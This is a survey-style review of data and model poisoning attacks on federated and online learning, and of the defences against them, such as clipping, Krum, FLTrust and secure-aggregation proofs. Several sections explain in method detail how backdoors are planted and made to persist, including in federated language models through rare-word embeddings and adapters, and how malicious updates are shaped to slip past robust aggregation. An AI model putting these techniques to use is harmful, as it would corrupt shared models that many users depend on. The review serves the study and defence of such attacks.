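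In 2021, leading attacks on federated learning assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that no realistic attacker could compromise so many, and they tested much smaller shares.

Their experiments covered untargeted attacks. The table shows what happened when the server simply averaged the updates.

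| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send chosen updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from these figures that even plain averaging is highly robust. This seems overstated for model poisoning, where one malicious client in 10,000 lowered the handwriting model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Their case is stronger for servers with simple defences. When 1% of clients were malicious, clipping or another form of robust aggregation kept the loss of accuracy below 1% in most settings. They also found that limiting how much data each client can contribute is a very effective defence against clients that only poison their data.

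In a service with a billion clients, though, even 0.01% is 100,000 devices.

These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings, because the updates from all the honest clients counteract an attack that lowers accuracy on every input, but do little to counteract a backdoor on rare inputs. Together, the studies suggest that clipping is a good defence against general damage and against backdoors on inputs that honest clients also hold, but is much less reliable when the attacker picks inputs that almost no other client has.

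In federated learning among organisations, such as a group of ten hospitals, every round may use every member's update, so one malicious member supplies 10% of the updates without having to wait for selection. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in such groups. They consider model poisoning unlikely there, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This judgement about who would attack does not cover a hospital whose systems someone has broken into.

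### How often the server selects an attacker

An attacker in a large service also has to wait for the server to choose one of its clients. If a fraction f of all clients is malicious and the server picks m clients at random, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose an attacker controls 100 of 1,000,000 clients, so f is 0.0001, and the server chooses 1,000 clients per round. The chance that it chooses none of the attacker's clients is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%, so it chooses at least one in about 9.5% of rounds. According to Sun and colleagues, a realistic service for mobile devices might have at least 10 million clients and choose 100 to 1,000 per round. The table shows how the chance changes with each of these numbers.

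| Clients in the service | Malicious clients | Chosen per round | Rounds with at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

If the server doesn't clip updates, an attacker can replace the model by taking part in a single round. An attacker who takes part in 9.5% of rounds gets that chance every ten or eleven rounds on average.

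With clipping, the same 100 devices can do very little to plant an ordinary backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed about 50 malicious clients among the 1,000 in a round. An attacker with 100 devices in a million will have two or more in the same round only about 0.5% of the time, and practically never 50. To average 50 per round, the attacker would need 5% of all clients, or 50,000 devices.

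The attacker could instead try to build up the backdoor slowly. In the one-parameter example with clipping at 1 and 1,000 clients per round, each malicious update moves the parameter by 0.001, so moving it by 3 takes 3,000 updates. With 100 devices in a million, the server receives one malicious update every ten rounds on average, and the attack takes 30,000 rounds. Common image and word-prediction models converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, although deployed models often continue training afterwards. An attacker with 10,000 devices would need only 300 rounds. This calculation assumes that honest clients' updates don't change the parameter between malicious updates, but they often do.

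### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest clients keep training the model after an attack, and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for an attacker with only one client.

How quickly a backdoor fades depends on when the attacker plants it and what triggers it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors from early rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates at that stage are large and mostly agree with each other. Backdoors planted when the model had nearly converged lasted much longer. Common trigger phrases also faded faster than unusual ones, probably because honest clients' text contained them. Even so, one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

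*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make backdoors last longer. In any round, a small number of parameters accounts for most of the change that honest clients make to the model. If the backdoor depends on those parameters, the next few rounds will probably erase it. The malicious client receives the shared model, so it can see which parameters changed most in the previous round. It then trains the backdoor using only the other parameters, which takes one extra line of code in the attack program.

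In a next-word prediction task, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy 11 rounds after the attacker left and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. This was one of Neurotoxin's better results. Zhang and colleagues say that across ten language and image tasks, it can double the lifetime of the best earlier backdoors. The server clipped updates in all of these experiments.

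The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who appears in 9.5% of rounds. After one appearance, the chance of waiting more than 11 rounds for the next is about 33%, so the ordinary backdoor would often lapse in between. The chance of waiting more than 67 rounds is about 0.1%. These figures are only illustrative, because they hold only if each appearance restores the backdoor to full strength, and a single client among 1,000 probably could not do that with clipping in place.

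The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiments supplied 10% of the updates in each of the 40 rounds it attacked, because the server chose only ten clients per round. They describe this attacker as weak because its 40 updates were about 0.2% of the 22,000 that the training run could involve. Matching the 10% share in a round of 1,000 clients would take 100 malicious clients. Small simulations can therefore understate how many malicious clients an attack would need in a large service, even when the attacker sends a low percentage of all updates. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, which also used ten clients per round, have the same limitation.

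### Attackers that do not coordinate

Many attacks on robust aggregation require the malicious clients to exchange information so that they can imitate the spread of honest updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic for large attacks. Earlier work typically assumed that about 20% of clients were malicious, which means 200,000 devices in a service with a million clients. Keeping that many devices in contact would require a botnet, and firewalls might detect the traffic. If a single server controlled the devices, losing it could also end the attack.

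In the XFED attack, each malicious client works alone. The imagined scenario is malware that spreads to many phones, detects when a phone is taking part in federated learning and alters the update before the phone sends it. The client computes an honest update from the phone's own data, then adds a fixed pattern of changes. All the infected phones pursue the same goal because they run the same malware. Each client chooses how strongly to apply the pattern based on how the shared model has changed over past rounds. The client doesn't need to know how the server combines updates or which defence the server uses.

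The attack is untargeted. Mouri and colleagues report that it got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks in tests on six datasets. They conclude that federated learning is substantially less secure than researchers had believed. This partly challenges the more reassuring view of Shejwalkar and colleagues. XFED removes the need to coordinate devices, but the attacker still has to infect them. The simulations don't address whether malware could get past phone security on a large enough share of a billion phones. Mouri and colleagues also mention that running fake clients on emulators would be cheaper, though a service that verifies its clients might detect them.

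Other recent work makes attacks easier by changing only the training data, without directly altering the update. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to produce pictures of one class labelled as another, for use against systems that inspect factory products. It reports an average attack success rate 83.97% higher than earlier methods, with a loss of less than 8.87% in accuracy on the main task. An operator could notice a loss near the top of that range.

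### Federated language models

A language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each word or word fragment, are a natural place to hide a backdoor. In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, embeddings made up 94% of the parameters, and each client updated only the embeddings of words in its own text. A rare word's embedding therefore stays almost unchanged from round to round.

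*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) poisons only the embeddings of rare words. Clipping at the tightest limit that did not harm normal performance disturbed the attack somewhat during training, but the final backdoor was nearly as effective as without clipping. The backdoor still worked about 75% of the time when enough noise was added to noticeably interfere with the main task. Neurotoxin made it possible to use a single word as a trigger, which earlier attacks could not do because honest updates almost always overwrote that word's embedding.

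Large language models have too many parameters for most clients to train or send in full. Developers can instead freeze the original model and have the clients train an adapter, a much smaller set of added weights that changes how the model behaves. The clients send only their adapter updates, and the server averages them.

Freezing the original model does not prevent model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored adapter, subtracts the current adapter from it and multiplies the difference by m/s, as before. Clipping limits this attack in the same way. A client could easily hold enough poisoned samples to train such an adapter, since fewer than 100 were enough when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo. But the server would average that client's update with the other clients' updates, so the number of samples matters less than how often the client takes part and how large an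 update the server accepts.

The small size of an adapter might make lasting backdoors harder to plant. Wang and colleagues found that smaller networks were harder to backdoor. Neurotoxin also relies on weights that honest clients rarely change, and an adapter has fewer of them. But the frozen model already contains a detailed representation of language, so an adapter may need only a small change to connect a trigger to a new response. Wang and colleagues' experiments used small image and text models that clients trained in full, so they can't show which effect is stronger in a large model with an adapter.

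## Which defences hold up in federated learning?

Simple defences stop crude attacks, such as a single client sending an enormous update. They are much less effective against attackers who keep their updates close to the honest ones, especially when honest clients hold very different data. In the broadest recent comparison, giving the server its own small, clean dataset protected best against untargeted attacks, but many services don't have one. Most defences also require access to each client's update, which secure aggregation hides.

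### How the main defences work

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Most of the defences build on a handful of ideas.

Norm clipping, described in the previous section, limits the length of each update. The limit is hard to set because honest clients' updates are long early in training and short later on. Developers often also add random noise to the averaged model to blur the small malicious change that clipping still allows.

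To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that the clients sent for each parameter and takes the middle one. To compute a trimmed mean, it drops a fixed number of the sorted values at each end and averages the rest. Both rules need a majority of honest clients.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. Let n be the number of clients in a round and f the number of malicious ones that the server has to withstand. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. It then applies only the update with the lowest total. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so a round of 100 clients can contain at most 48 malicious ones. In practice, the server has to guess f. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. Bulyan builds on Krum by using it repeatedly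 to select a set of updates and then taking a trimmed mean of that set, which requires n to be at least 4f + 3.

Suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for a model with one parameter, so the honest average is 1.1. A fifth, malicious client sends either −10 or 0.85. The table shows the combined update in each case.

| Rule | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
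| Mean | −1.12 | 1.05 |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The update of −10 makes the mean negative. The median barely changes, because the middle value of the sorted list (−10, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5) is 1.0. The trimmed mean leaves out −10 and 1.5 and averages the other three. With five clients and f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. It selects 1.0, which has the lowest score at 0.05, while −10 scores more than 237.

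An attacker who sends 0.85 defeats Krum with a value that looks like an honest update. Its two nearest neighbours are 0.8 and 1.0, so its score is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, the lowest of the five. The server applies the attacker's update and discards the four honest ones. A shift of 0.25 does little harm once, but the attacker can repeat it for every parameter in every round. Plain averaging handles this attacker best.

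FLTrust does not need a majority of clients to be honest. The server trains the current model on a small clean dataset to get its own update, g₀. It then measures the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score is this similarity, with negative values set to 0 so that updates pointing away from g₀ are ignored. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so a client can't gain influence by sending a longer one. It then averages the updates, weighted by their trust scores. An update with a similarity of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2.

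FLAME combines several of these ideas. The server groups updates by direction and removes those outside the main group. It clips the rest to the median length of all the updates, so the limit adjusts as training proceeds. It then averages the clipped updates and adds noise in proportion to that median length.

### Attacks that stay within the normal spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do harm without sending unusual updates, contrary to what early defences assumed. In this attack, all the malicious clients send the same values, each a small distance from the honest average, measured in standard deviations of the honest values. If a few honest clients send values even further from the average on the same side, the malicious values become the median.

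Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients with values beyond the malicious one. Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attacker can move 1.75 standard deviations from the average, because about 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point and 4% of 50 is two. This slightly overestimates the limit, because only 26 clients are honest and 4% of 26 is about one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count only honest clients in their formula, which gives a limit of about 1.4 standard deviations.

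The attacker can estimate the average and spread of the clients' updates without seeing anyone else's. It uses the updates that its own clients would have sent if they were honest. This works because the clients in the experiments held similar data.

Baruch and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs with 51 clients, and it reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% malicious clients and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. These must be relative drops, which would leave the model at about 20% accuracy under Krum. Plain averaging did best, with a 28% drop, because the honest clients diluted the shift. Under Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

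The same approach can plant a backdoor. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, the attackers trained a model to assign a chosen class to any photograph with a bright square in one corner, while keeping each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. The attack success rate was 95.1% under Krum, 84.3% under Bulyan and 80.7% under the trimmed mean, but only 7.3% under plain averaging. Averaging isn't safe either, because the backdoor worked every time with a larger shift on a dataset of handwritten digits, and model replacement defeats averaging with a single client.

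Later attackers looked for the most harmful update that a defence would still accept. In the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that targets Krum, the attacker estimates which way each parameter is moving and builds an update that pushes every parameter the other way. The attacker then searches for a size at which Krum would still select this update. If the search fails, the attacker adds more malicious updates like it. These updates are close together, so they count as each other's near neighbours and lower each other's scores.

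An attacker can use the Min-Max attack without knowing the server's rule. The attacker starts with the average honest update and shifts it in a harmful direction as far as possible, while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. In the five-client example, the two most distant honest updates are 0.8 and 1.5, which are 0.7 apart, so the attacker can go as low as 0.8. This update would not stand out to a server that looks for unusually distant updates. A variant called Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances instead of the largest distance.

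The practical damage from these attacks is less clear. *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the server used no defence. Researchers had usually tested them on single gradients or on updates from a few training steps. In more realistic training, the permitted deviation was too small to cancel out honest clients' progress.

### How the defences compare in the same tests

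Raj and colleagues point out that published defences are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, attack settings and measures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran all their attacks and defences in the same system, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They split the data evenly among clients in some tests and unevenly in others. The table gives averages over these conditions. The two accuracy columns cover model poisoning attacks, which were mostly untargeted. The last column covers attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer, mostly backdoors.

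| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success rate, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs, so FLTrust prevented nearly all of the damage. Its server had clean data from the same source as the clients' data, a big advantage that other servers may lack. A keyboard company, for example, may have no clean sample of what people type in private messages.

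Norm clipping helped against general damage but hardly reduced the success of backdoors, which fits the previous section's finding that a backdoor may need only a small change. Krum blocked many backdoors, but it did worse than plain averaging on digit classification when attackers tried to lower accuracy.

The crude attacks, which send random noise or reverse the direction of an honest update, did the most damage on average. They lowered accuracy more than Min-Max did because several of the 17 defences failed against large disturbances. The attack by Baruch and colleagues hardly affected the photograph model, which still reached 70.1% accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the standard formula made the shift too small for that dataset and that an attacker would have to tune the shift by hand. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, includes a version of the attack that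 adapts the size of the shift. A defence that withstands the attack at one fixed shift may still fail when the shift is tuned.

Attacks that hide among honest updates became much stronger when clients held different data. When each client sent a single gradient per round, the digit model's average accuracy under the Min-Max attack was 87.2% with evenly split data and 27.6% with unevenly split data. When honest updates are further apart, a malicious update can differ more from them without standing out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists when data is split unevenly across clients.

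### When an honest client looks like an attacker

The server can't reliably tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) derived a mathematical limit from this observation in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

A small example shows why the limit exists. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and 10 clients send 1. If the ten are honest, the correct average is 0.1, and if they are malicious, it is 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

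More generally, suppose a share δ of the clients sends the value a and the rest send 0. The unavoidable error is then δa/2. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest client's value and the average over all honest clients, which measures how much honest clients differ. If all the clients are honest, ζ² is δ(1 − δ)a², which is close to δa² when δ is small. The square of the unavoidable error is then about δζ²/4.

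Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general version. Here δ is the share of malicious clients, and ζ² limits the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method, there are cases in which:

expected final loss − lowest possible loss ≥ constant × δζ²/μ

The number μ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The minimum error doubles if the malicious share doubles. Training for longer doesn't reduce this error, and it disappears only if there are no attackers or all honest clients have the same gradients.

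The theorem describes the worst case, but ordinary defences do badly on uneven data even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the median. With Krum and the median, the model learned only the two or three most common digits.

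The model therefore becomes less accurate for people whose data resemble few other clients' data, such as patients at the only hospital that treats a rare disease or speakers of an uncommon dialect. Dropping unusual updates could also help a backdoor attacker who targets rare inputs, because the server may ignore the honest clients that have correct examples of those inputs.

The mimic attack exploits this by having every malicious client copy the update of the same honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight. No filter can separate the copies from the original by their content. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and digits divided unevenly among the honest ones, accuracy fell to 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%.

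Karimireddy and colleagues propose a partial remedy called bucketing. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies its usual rule to the averages. These averages vary less than the individual updates, so the rule is less likely to discard a minority. With groups of two and no attacker, the median's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, Krum's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 53.2%, which is still poor.

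Bucketing also gives attackers more influence, because one malicious update can spoil a whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, groups of size s multiply the malicious share by s. With groups of two, five malicious clients out of 25 could spoil 5 of 13 groups, or 38%. This may be why bucketing combined with Krum had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested against model poisoning. *Fixing by Mixing* favours nearest-neighbour mixing, which combines similar updates instead of random ones, and found that it estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing.

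Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping, in which the server limits how far each update can be from the previous round's combined update, rather than from zero. With this rule, accuracy was 91.5% under the mimic attack. But in the broader tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, it was only slightly better than plain averaging.

The lower bound does not apply if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. Honest gradients then shrink towards zero during training, so an update that stays large stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the true optimum in this case if the malicious share is small enough, and they argue that large neural networks usually meet the condition. That is plausible for labelled photographs but less so for a phone keyboard, because two honest people may finish the same phrase differently and no model can predict both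 endings with certainty.

### What recent defences assume

Newer defences often depend less on a majority of similar clients, but they need some other source of trust. According to *GuardFed* (2025), defences that evaluate each update typically rely on a clean dataset collected by the server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) follows this approach and reports that its method clearly beats averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum on three image datasets.

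GShield doesn't need clean data on the server. It learns what honest updates look like during an opening phase and later rejects updates that don't fit. Sameera and colleagues, who developed it, report that it improved accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%. But the method assumes that no attacker takes part in the opening phase, which may be as hard to guarantee as clean data. If a client were infected before training, its updates would help define what GShield treats as honest.

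*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes the server knows that at least two specific clients are honest. The server reduces each update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most, groups the results and uses the known honest clients to identify the honest group. A second round of grouping tries to recover honest clients with unusual data. The number of attackers can be unknown and can change from round to round, which matters because malicious clients may behave honestly for a while to earn trust.

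*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents CRAFT, a defence that compresses each client's update and measures how much the compression distorts it and how small the result is. CRAFT gives less weight to clients whose measurements are far from those of the majority. With 9 malicious clients out of 25, it had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best defence in the other 11. The attacks included Min-Max and the one by Baruch and colleagues, so a recent defence can do well against both. However, the clients all held similar data, which makes defence easier.

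| Defence | What it requires | Attacks it is meant to stop or was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Kritharakis and colleagues | Clean data on the server | Label flipping, reversed updates and random noise, among others |
| GShield | An opening phase without attackers | Label flipping |
| EnCAgg | At least two clients known to be honest | Attackers who change their behaviour but don't know the server's rule |
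| CRAFT | An honest majority with similar data | Six standard model poisoning attacks |

GShield, EnCAgg and CRAFT improve on Krum by not requiring the number of attackers as an input. All four defences require access to individual updates.

The table also shows that some of these defences have been tested against only limited attacks. EnCAgg's threat model excludes attackers who know the server's rule, and GShield's covers only clients that mislabel their data. Shome and Eiers argue that an attack strong enough to do harm will probably also change how an update compresses. But an attacker who knew about CRAFT could search for harmful updates that compress normally, much as Fang and colleagues searched for harmful updates that Krum would select.

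Recent attacks show why this kind of test matters. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), a malicious client trains its update both to cause harm and to resemble honest updates, and uses feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance. This raised the attack success rate by 47.07% on average against nine robust aggregation rules. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) studies systems in which clients add noise to their updates for privacy. The attackers designed their updates with the server's robust aggregation rule as a constraint, and still stopped the model from training properly or made it much less accurate.

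### When the server cannot see single updates

Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so it can't sort individual values for a median, measure distances for Krum, compare directions for FLTrust and FLAME, or clip updates that are too long. An operator who wants to use these defences in their ordinary form has to give up some of the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

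Clipping is the easiest defence to restore. A client can check the length of its own update without knowing anything about the others, whereas Bulyan has to compare clients with each other. *SparseFed* (2021) gives this as a reason to prefer clipping when a system uses secure aggregation. A malicious client can't be trusted to check honestly, so each client also has to send a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the update's length is below the limit, which reveals nothing else about the update.

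*Armadillo* (2025) describes one way to build such a proof. The client first converts its update to whole numbers. Any whole number that isn't negative is the sum of four squares. If x is a value in the update and B is the limit, the client therefore looks for four whole numbers that satisfy:

B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

If B is 5 and x is 3, the four squares must add up to 16, and 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² works. If x is 6, they would have to add up to −11, which is impossible. For a whole update, the client replaces x² with the sum of the squares of all its values, and proves, without revealing any of the numbers, that the equation holds. Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a large number, as a clock does at 12, so the client must also prove that the numbers are too small to wrap around.

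These proofs take a lot of computing. In *RoFL* (2021), the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and add up the updates for a model with 262,000 parameters. A round with 1,000 clients would therefore take more than five hours of computing, although the work could be split among many machines. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at the same speed a model with a billion parameters would take about 20 hours per client. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model would reduce this time considerably.

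A client could also, in principle, prove that it carried out the training step correctly. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems use proofs of simpler statements because of the computation required of clients. Even a proof of correct training would not show that the client's data had not been poisoned. A proof that an update's length is within the limit protects the server only as much as clipping does, so a backdoor on rare inputs that fits under the limit would still pass.

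## How can an attacker steer a model that learns from a stream, and what stops it?

A few dozen poisoned samples can move a simple online model a long way if the learning rate is high and the samples pass the learner's filters. To keep the model there, the attacker has to keep adding poisoned samples, because clean samples move it back. Limiting the size of inputs only slows such attacks, but filters that compare each sample with clean examples of its class can sometimes block them completely.

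### What a stream gives the attacker

Developers usually shuffle a fixed dataset before training, so an attacker can't choose when the model sees a poisoned sample. In a stream, the attacker can wait until the model is easy to influence, see how it responds to one poisoned sample and adjust the next. Operators also have little time to inspect the data. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that, to save computation, services that need fast updates may monitor only a simple measure such as accuracy.

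### The smallest number of poisoned samples

The learning rate limits how fast anyone can move the model. Suppose no gradient is longer than R. One step then moves the weights by at most (learning rate) × R, so moving them a distance D takes at least this many steps:

D / (learning rate × R)

If D is 2, the learning rate is 0.05 and R is 1, the attacker needs at least 2 / (0.05 × 1) = 40 poisoned samples. If the learning rate is constant, this minimum does not depend on how much honest data the model has already seen, as in the earlier worked example of a trigger.

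In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is never longer than the input, so R is the length of the longest input that the learner accepts. A real attack usually needs more poisoned items than the minimum, because the gradient shrinks as the model starts to fit them and clean items that arrive in between tend to move the model in the opposite direction.

Many learners lower the learning rate over time, which gives early items more influence. Suppose the rate is 0.1 divided by the square root of the item's position in the stream, and R is 1. An attacker then needs at least 115 samples to move the weights by 2 if the attack begins at the start of the stream, but about 500 if it begins after 400 honest items.

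### Choosing where to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two attacker goals. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, for example when a company trains a model on a stream and then deploys it unchanged. A fully online attacker wants the model to perform badly throughout the stream, for example when a tool keeps learning while it predicts share prices.

The experiments used linear classifiers and streams of 400 items, of which the attacker could replace a limited number. To choose the replacements, the attacker calculates how a small change to each item would affect the attack's goal. Changing one item alters the next model, which alters the one after it, so the calculation multiplies the effects of all the later updates.

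Wang and Chaudhuri tested three ways to pick positions:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever item currently has the largest effect.
- The Interval attack tries different blocks of consecutive items and keeps the most harmful one.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack alters a block at the start to teach the model a wrong rule, then alters evenly spaced items later to maintain it.

The experiments used one artificial dataset, made of two clusters of points, and three real ones: handwritten digits, pictures of shoes, and emails. On the real datasets, the attacks did more damage than label flipping or an older method that ignored the order of the data. The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally best against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce was best over the whole stream.

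The best positions to attack depended on the learning rate. When the rate was constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model mostly changed items near the end of the stream. When it fell in proportion to 1/position, they changed items near the start, and these learners were the most vulnerable. On three of the four datasets, this rate was 0.25 divided by the position. If R is 1, the first 100 items can together move the weights by about 1.3 and the other 300 by only about 0.35, so an early mistake is hard to correct later.

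### Attacking without knowing the future

The attacker in those experiments knew the whole stream in advance. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops this assumption. Its attacker sees the current model and each new item, and can alter the item before the learner receives it. The paper treats the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker tries to minimise a total that counts both the model's distance from the attacker's target and the size of the alterations.

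The attacker uses past items to simulate what might arrive next. It plans a series of alterations for the simulated items, makes only the first one, and plans again when the next real item arrives. A second version of the attack trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the alterations.

In one test, a program had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 items, the attacker's total score, where lower is better, was 3,643 without an attack and 1,265 with planning. An attacker who knew the entire stream did only slightly better, at 1,256. Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tests on real datasets, with 300 items each. The planning attacker matched the one who knew the entire stream in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. The attacker typically made large changes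 early on and smaller ones later to hold the model in place.

These results make Wang and Chaudhuri's all-knowing attacker less unrealistic than it seems, at least when new data resemble old data. However, they are of little use for judging attacks with few poisoned samples, because Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every item.

### Holding the model away from the truth

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, calculate where a model settles if the attack never stops. In their setup, a "teacher" provides correct labels, a "student" learns from them, and an attacker replaces each label with a mixture:

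altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label

The attacker chooses a to bring the student close to a target model, but pays a cost for large alterations. The number C sets how high this cost is. For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best attack moves the student this fraction of the way from the correct model to the target:

d = 1/(C + 1)

If the target is a classifier that gives the opposite of every correct answer, the student's weights settle at (1 − 2d) times the correct weights. While d is below 0.5, the weights keep the correct sign and every answer stays right. Once d exceeds 0.5, which happens when C falls below 1, every answer is wrong, so a slightly stronger attack can take accuracy from 100% to 0%.

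Small batches are more exposed. If the attacker looks only one step ahead and applies the same a to a whole batch of P items, the student on average moves this far:

d = 1/(C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

If C is 2, d is 0.33 for very large batches but 0.6 for batches of one, which is past the tipping point. When the model learns from one item at a time, the attacker can tailor each alteration to its item. An attacker who can tailor the alteration to every item in a large batch gains the same advantage.

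Honest labels in the same batch weaken the attack. If the attacker can alter only a share ρ of the labels in large batches, and doesn't compensate for the rest, d becomes 1/(C/ρ + 1). When C is 1, an attacker who controls all the labels moves the student halfway to the target, and one who controls 10% moves it about 9% of the way. Long-term control in this model therefore depends on the attacker's share of the data, as general damage does, though a fixed number of samples may be enough to move the student briefly.

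Margiotta and colleagues found a similar collapse in accuracy with logistic regression and three neural networks on real images, although two of the networks retrained only their last layer. In their simple models, an attacker who looked one step ahead did almost as well as one who knew the future, whereas the short-sighted attack that Zhang and colleagues tested did badly. This is probably because Margiotta and colleagues calibrated their attack, giving the next step extra weight to account for the lasting effect of each change. They did not test any defences.

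### Preparing the model for one damaging batch

An operator who monitors accuracy can stop training when accuracy starts to fall. Pang and colleagues designed a delayed attack that keeps accuracy normal until one last batch ruins the model. They call that batch the trigger batch, but it contains no hidden pattern like a backdoor trigger and can even consist of clean data.

The attack exploits how learning from one batch affects performance on other data. A small training step on a batch changes the loss on other data by approximately:

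−(learning rate) × (gradient on the other data · gradient on the batch)

The dot is a dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Normally it is positive, so learning from one batch also lowers the loss on other data. In the preparation phase, the attacker chooses each alteration to keep the model accurate for now while making the dot product for the final batch strongly negative. A step on that batch then raises the loss on everything else. The attacker has to know the final batch in advance or supply it.

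*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many updates also avoids obvious changes to clean samples. Pang and colleagues found that four anomaly detectors rated their altered images as more normal than images from a one-step attack.

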